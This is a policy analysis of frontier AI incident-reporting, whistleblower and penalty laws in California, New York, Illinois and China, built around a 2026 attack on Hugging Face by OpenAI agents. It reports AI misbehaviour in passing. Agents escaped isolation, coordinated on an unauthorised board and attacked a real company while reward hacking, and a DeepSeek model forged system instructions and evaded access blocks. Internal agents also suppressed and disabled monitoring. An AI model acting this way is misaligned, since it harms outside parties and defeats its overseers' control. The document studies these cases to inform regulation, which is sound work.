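The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines an incident slightly more broadly than the reporting part does, also counting the theft of model weights if it leads to property damage or loss. The broader definition affects which employees qualify for whistleblower protection, because their jobs must concern such incidents. It does not add to what a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services.

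A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency law. An employee who learned that managers had decided to hide a reportable incident would qualify on the second ground, even if nobody was in danger. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with the authority to investigate.

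That list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though the Office receives incident reports. An employee who wrote to the Office directly would have to rely on California's older general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which also protects employees outside safety roles.

The company may not punish an employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal.

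Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except for any officer or director the employee has accused.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. New York's general labour law already protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health, but the RAISE Act does not require a laboratory to set up an anonymous reporting channel or to tell its directors about the reports it receives.

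### TC260's call for reporting and shared warnings

In Framework 1.0, available in English as AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), TC260 recommends tracking vulnerabilities, threats and safety incidents affecting AI products, and setting up a mechanism for developers and service providers to report and share information about them. It also calls for emergency plans and drills, and advises service providers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the competent authorities.

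These recommendations combine information sharing and incident reporting, which American officials treat separately. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. A laboratory that warned its rivals that models had found a common flaw in test environments would be sharing information. Of the two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only incident reporting.

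TC260's advice is broader, but it does not make clear which events a company should report, to which office or by when. Framework 1.0 does not define an AI safety incident or set a deadline.

### China's binding measures on cybersecurity incidents

The binding duty comes from measures that the CAC issued in September 2025 and that took effect on 1 November. In a question-and-answer text, the CAC explained that the measures add detail to a duty that the Cybersecurity Law already imposed, and that other governments, including the United States and the European Union, have similar rules.

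The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (China Law Library's English translation) define an incident broadly, as any event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human error, a software defect or a natural disaster. The reporting duty applies to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one, including every AI laboratory there.

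An annex sorts incidents into four levels. AnJie Broad Law Firm's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) sets out the criteria, some of which follow. An incident needs to meet only one criterion to be placed in a level, and incidents that meet none are classed as "general".

| Criterion | Significant | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
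| People whose personal data leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | 100 million or more |
| Complete failure of critical infrastructure | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| People who lose transport or utilities | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |

The lowest financial threshold is a loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000), less than a thousandth of the $1 billion in the American definition of catastrophic risk. But none of the criteria that AnJie Broad lists is based on deaths or injuries, although each level has a catch-all category for other threats. Several criteria concern politics and information. For example, if hackers put illegal content on the homepage of a major provincial news site for half an hour, the incident is significant, the same level as a loss of 5 million yuan.

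The two systems treat the theft of model weights differently. A Chinese laboratory could have to report the theft within hours if the authorities regarded the weights as important data, or if the direct loss passed 5 million yuan. Whether the loss was that large would be open to argument, because the laboratory would still have its own copy. An American laboratory would not have to report the theft under the state laws until someone was hurt.

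The time limit depends on who operates the affected network. If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, the operator has one hour to tell the responsible regulator and the police. Central government bodies and their affiliates have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office. All other operators, including ordinary AI companies, have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. The measures also give the regulator half an hour to report the most serious infrastructure cases to the national authorities.

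Lawyers disagree about whether minor incidents must be reported. According to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, the deadlines apply to every incident regardless of severity. China Law Library's translation limits the duty to the three most severe levels, and AnJie Broad notes that the official reporting website offers only those three as options. The narrower reading looks more likely, though AnJie Broad advises cautious companies to report "general" incidents, the lowest level, until the CAC clarifies the point.

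Operators can rarely find out what went wrong within four hours, so they can start by reporting their name, the affected systems, the time, the harm and the steps they have taken. The sources differ on the deadline for the rest. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours. AnJie Broad's version requires only a timely supplement, but its translation of the official form allows 72 hours after the first report. Operators must submit the full analysis, including causes, responsibility and lessons, within 30 days after the incident is over.

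Under the measures, an operator that took proper precautions, followed its plan and reported on time may receive a reduced penalty or none, while one whose late or false report led to serious harm faces a heavier penalty. The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws offer no equivalent leniency.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Cybersecurity incident, probably of the upper three levels |
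| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Suspected crimes go to the police immediately |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Provincial cyberspace office |
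| Later report | Optional | Optional | Required within 30 days after the incident ends |
| Duty to tell the public about each incident | None | None | None |

### What Chinese laboratories have disclosed

The measures do not require a Chinese laboratory to tell the public if its agents attack another company. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asked in October 2026 whether one would. He writes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies, so their technical papers are one of the few sources of information.

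Those papers disclose some failures. DeepSeek reported that a model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had blocked its access by other routes. Moonshot reported that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outside company, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator with evidence of either.

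DeepSeek's case also shows a gap in the Chinese measures, which do not cover a model that deceives its developer without damaging a network. The crash of internal systems could be reportable if it caused enough loss, but the forged instructions would not be. Under the American item on deception, the forgery could be reportable if the model was above the computing threshold and its behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

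Chinese rules also restrict some voluntary disclosure. Z.ai published a ledger of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, describing them as already public. It later removed the ledger, and its website now refers readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Colville concludes that such disclosures depend on the government's discretion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

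The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of these definitions. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, so the public first learned of it from the victim.

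The agents were being evaluated on their cybersecurity skills. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation scored them. According to Colville, OpenAI named as a primary cause reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

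#### Under California's law

SB 53 was already in force. Its items on stolen weights and loss of control would apply only if the attack led to death or injury, which is unlikely for an intrusion into a website that hosts software. The item on catastrophic risk would apply only if the harm exceeded the law's thresholds. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the words, but that alone does not make an incident reportable.

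The incident is plausibly reportable only under the item on deception, which has several parts. OpenAI's agents defeated a control, since the company meant to isolate them. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because an evaluation of hacking skill is not designed to make agents deceive the company running it. OpenAI could reply that a test of breaking into systems encourages exactly this kind of behaviour, but the test did not call for breaking into a real company.

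It is harder to tell whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. An agent can escape through a weakness in a barrier without lying about it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents as the likely cause, so its monitoring failed, but that doesn't mean the agents misled it. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents' messages included plans to hide from OpenAI's staff.

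The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably did here, because hundreds of agents coordinated a successful, unsupervised attack on a real company, which comes close to the cyberattack that SB 53 names in its definition of that risk. However, the attack was aimed at a scoring system, which is far short of $1 billion in damage.

A cautious company would have reported the attack, but there was a reasonable legal argument for not doing so. If OpenAI's finding on 20 July counts as discovery, its deadline was 4 August. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether it sent California a report, because such reports are confidential. Unless OpenAI or an official disclosed the report, the first official public mention of it would be in the state's yearly summary, which is due from January 2027 and omits company names.

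California could also learn of the attack from OpenAI's summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the company must send to the Office of Emergency Services. A later assessment that left out the attack would be seriously incomplete.

#### Under New York's law

If the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, an identical attack in 2027 would raise the same questions there, because the definition is the same. The deadline would differ, though, since a finding on 20 July would have to be reported by 23 July, or earlier if the company already had facts that supported a reasonable belief. The reasonable-belief trigger helps when the facts are uncertain, but not when they are clear and the dispute is over the meaning of "deceptive techniques".

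New York's original version would have been clearer. The June 2025 bill required each "safety incident" to be reported within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services (Willkie, 2025). Safety incidents included a frontier model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the theft or escape of a model's weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The 2026 amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but replaced this definition with California's narrower one.

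#### If a Chinese laboratory had caused it

If the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory and had attacked a model-hosting site in China, the site would be a network operator and would have four hours from learning of the incident to classify and report it. A direct loss of more than 5 million yuan would make the incident significant, and investigating and rebuilding the damaged systems could cost that much. The duty to report would not depend on whether the incident involved deception or catastrophic risk.

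The laboratory's own duty is less certain. The reporting form requires information about the organisation where the incident occurred, which suggests that the CAC had victims in mind. If the escaped agents also damaged the laboratory's systems, it would have to report that damage once it reached the reporting threshold. It would also have to tell the police immediately of any suspected crime, though its lawyers might conclude that an attack no employee intended was not a crime.

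If the site were abroad, as Hugging Face is, the foreign victim would have no duty to report under the Chinese measures. The laboratory might then be the only party in China that knew of the incident, and it is doubtful that Chinese law would require it to report. SB 53 could still require it to report the incident to California if its model was above the computing threshold.

| Rule | Would the attack be reportable? |
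|---|---|
| California, items on stolen weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control | No, unless it caused injury or more than $1 billion in damage |
| California, item on deception | Arguably, if the agents deceived OpenAI |
| New York from 2027 | Same answers, with a 72-hour limit |
| New York's June 2025 text | Probably, as autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested |
| China, a Chinese site as victim | Yes, by the site, if the loss or leak was large enough |
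| China, a foreign site as victim | Doubtful, unless the laboratory's own network suffered |

### Whether the state definition is too narrow

A narrow list helps keep the number of reports manageable. Reward hacking is common, and Colville quotes researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team who regard it as an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. If every attempt to cheat in a test were reportable, laboratories could send thousands of reports a month to offices with few specialists, and the serious ones would be easy to miss.

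However, a list that mostly covers incidents causing injury leaves out the events from which officials could learn the most. Aviation regulators found that near misses are more frequent than crashes and often have the same causes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and controllers report near misses, with some protection from penalties. The Hugging Face attack was a near miss because it exposed an isolation failure before agents had used it to cause a disaster.

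The legislatures could also require companies to report unauthorised access by a frontier model to an outside organisation's computer systems. This would not invite thousands of reports, and it would leave out cheating that stays within a laboratory's own test environment. A company could apply the rule without deciding whether its model had been deceptive, and the Hugging Face attack would have qualified on the first day.

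## Who enforces the state laws, and whether federal policy could displace them

State attorneys general can sue a large frontier developer for hiding a critical safety incident or for ignoring its own frontier AI framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in all three states. The Trump administration wants a lighter national policy to override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute overriding them.

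### Who can seek penalties

Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a large frontier developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but cannot fine a company that fails to send them.

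In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, supervises developers. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that breaks the Act, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for the first breach to $3 million for any later one. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, although the PYMNTS summary still uses the incident list from the June 2025 bill. *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), a secondary source from AI Law Wiki, lists a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement.

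Illinois sets the same penalties as New York, and only its Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

People harmed by an AI system cannot collect these penalties. If a model's unsupervised cyberattack shut down a hospital, neither the hospital nor its patients could sue the developer under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the Illinois law also gives private parties no right to sue. Employees are the main exception in California, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes their remedies as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees.

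Victims can still sue under older laws, such as those on negligence and defective products. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The frontier laws may help these victims indirectly, because plaintiffs can compare what a company did with what it promised in its published framework.

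### How large the penalties are

Legislators in both California and New York reduced the penalties before the laws took their present form. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million during negotiations. New York's maximum also fell by 90%. SB 1047 would have set the maximum as a share of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

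| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | 10 per cent of the training run's computing cost | 30 per cent of that cost |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million |
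| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one if the model's training run used 10^26 operations and cost $139 million. Both maximums would have been ten times higher for a run ten times larger, whereas the current maximums do not depend on model size.

A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier, which has just over $500 million in annual revenue, and about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $50 billion. Investors also supply far more money than any penalty could take away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that venture capitalists put $366 billion into California's AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. An article in the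 New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes under the RAISE Act "modest". China's top fine for a network security failure, 10 million yuan, is only a little higher than $1 million.

Suppose a company has promised a safety test that would delay a release by two weeks and cost $20 million in lost sales. If it expects a 50 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty for skipping the test, the expected penalty is $500,000, which is not enough on its own to give it a financial reason to run the test. A court's finding that it broke its safety promise could cost it more, by driving away customers or helping plaintiffs in other cases.

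The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53's penalty clause does not explain. If a company failed to assess three new models for four kinds of risk each, a court might count three violations or twelve, for a maximum of $3 million or $12 million.

### Complaints under SB 53

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The public complaints so far have come from outsiders and show which promises are easiest to check.

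In February, critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the Attorney General has not announced any action on the complaint.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a broader accusation, made in September by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving the model a risk tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project found no risk tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra.

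OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and described the May document as an explanation of how its practices meet particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older document has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model.

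This looks like a stronger case for a penalty than most, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. It also supports the concern that penalties will push companies towards vaguer promises, because OpenAI would have been safer from this complaint if its framework had mentioned no tiers.

### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, relying mainly on older laws. The caption of his department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statute on public nuisances, which are activities that harm a whole community. Reuters called the case the first state lawsuit over the AI cyberattacks.

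Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report most of the cases if nobody was hurt and no model had deceived the company.

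In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This episode comes closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It could fall under the item on deception if the agents misled OpenAI and the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

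The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties, and only for breaches of the duties it lists. An unsafe test breaches those duties only if the company had promised to test more safely. Under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

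Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, but California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer a company misled. With 100,000 such customers, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant, far more than SB 53 allows for a single breach. Bonta would first have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and judges have discretion over the amount.

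OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state complains of a lack of openness. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, and the California Department of Justice's press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), published on Independent.com, announced the subpoena soon afterwards. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

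Private groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that they want a court to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves.

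### New York's preparations

New York is building a more specialised enforcement system than California's. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which was later vetoed, would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, but New York will have one, called DIGIT.

In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the New York office's first full-time appointment. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has since opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The office has also set quarterly deadlines for their summaries of internal risk, according to the same article.

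DIGIT will also have outside technical help. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with the office to review companies' frameworks. This could narrow the gap in expertise between the few officials who judge the documents and the model developers who write them.

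Large frontier developers must pay for the office. If it cost $12 million a year and eight companies split that equally, each would pay $1.5 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. The charge lets the office hire staff without relying on penalties, which would be unreliable income if companies mostly obeyed the law.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit in her office to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will also supply technical expertise to other investigations and that her office has encouraged employees of AI companies to submit complaints. Such complaints matter because the Act has no whistleblower section, and a regulator would struggle to learn from public documents that a company had skipped a test.

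The scope of the department's rulemaking power is the least certain part of New York's system. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad, and Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The Act is about transparency, so it would easily support a rule requiring more detailed reports. But a rule dictating how a company designs its models would probably face a legal challenge, because the 2026 amendment removed the Act's direct limits on releasing dangerous models.

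### The executive order and the pressure on states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. A federal agency's regulation can do the same if Congress gave the agency that power. An executive order, which is an instruction from the president to the federal government, cannot override a state law by itself.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, therefore works indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI rules also lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband programme. A state might repeal a law to keep the money, even if the law was constitutional.

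Pressure can lead a state to replace its AI law without a court ruling, as happened in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any judge decided the cases, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

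The White House also lobbied directly against Utah's HB 286, a bill similar to SB 53. It would have covered developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with at least $500 million in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

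In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comments on another theory of preemption. Under its proposed policy statement, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The theory would fit SB 53 poorly in any case, because a company can publish honest safety documents without violating the federal ban on deception.

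No court had ruled on the administration's arguments by late November. California and New York have shown no sign of retreating, and Bonta's office says he has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord with Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and nobody can enforce it in court.

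A voluntary agreement does not preempt state laws, so the signatories must still obey them. The signatories could make parts of the accord, such as the external auditor provision, enforceable by copying them into their frontier AI frameworks.

The accord matters more in the debate over state regulation, where opponents can cite it as evidence that national oversight already exists. Supporters can reply that the companies signed it the same month California opened its investigation into OpenAI, whose voluntary promises of strict control are part of the state's case.

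Some developers do want federal rules that bind them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in September for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. Such calls do not show how much state law a company wants Congress to remove, because it can sincerely want strict federal rules and also prefer one regulator to three.

### Accepting a federal rule by choice

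The offices that receive incident reports in California and New York can each designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's, if it is at least as strict. In California, a developer must first declare to the Office of Emergency Services that it intends to follow the federal standard. If it then fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53, and the state's Attorney General can still seek a penalty. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration weakened it.

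If a federal agency required reports of critical safety incidents within 48 hours, New York could designate that rule, and a company could use one procedure for both governments by sending New York a copy of the federal report. New York would still require the company's published framework, model reports and disclosure statement, because the option covers only incident reporting. Neither state could accept a federal limit of 30 days. The White House accord would not qualify either, since it deals with internal controls and sets no reporting standard.

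### Bills in Congress

Congress poses the most serious threat to the state laws because it could preempt them without the states' consent. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year version that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted in June 2026. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

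In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers above 10^26 operations. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These are the central subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The three statutes could survive if "new" means obligations that states create after the federal law, but most of their requirements would be blocked if it means any obligation beyond the federal ones.

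On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, so the federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

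A federal floor is easy to apply to a single number but harder to apply to a whole statute. If the federal reporting limit were five days, New York's 72-hour limit would survive and California's 15-day limit would not. But Illinois requires an audit and might define an incident more narrowly than Congress did, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

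Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, so a bill that removes state protections has poor prospects from January 2027. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and will be well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto by Trump. Federal minimum standards would therefore need Republican support, so the state laws will probably remain the main binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk when New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January.

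### The case for state rules and the case for a national one

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, makes the main argument for a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA president Matt Schruers told a December panel that conflicting state rules and definitions burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

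These objections are weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI regulation as a whole. Few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and small firms that only use such models have no duties under these statutes. The three laws also share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they create a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. Where the laws still differ, such as on reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit, a company can follow the strictest rule.

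Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, defends state laws as experiments Congress can learn from, and says of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the kind SB 53 and the RAISE Act address, to the federal government. A federal agency could also test models against classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, which state officials are unlikely to see.

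The same division of labour is a reason to keep the state laws for now, because Congress has not yet written the federal part. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. This would give companies a common standard without a gap when neither level of government required them to disclose catastrophic risks. State attorneys general would still be useful after Congress acted, since they could sue when a federal administration chose not to.
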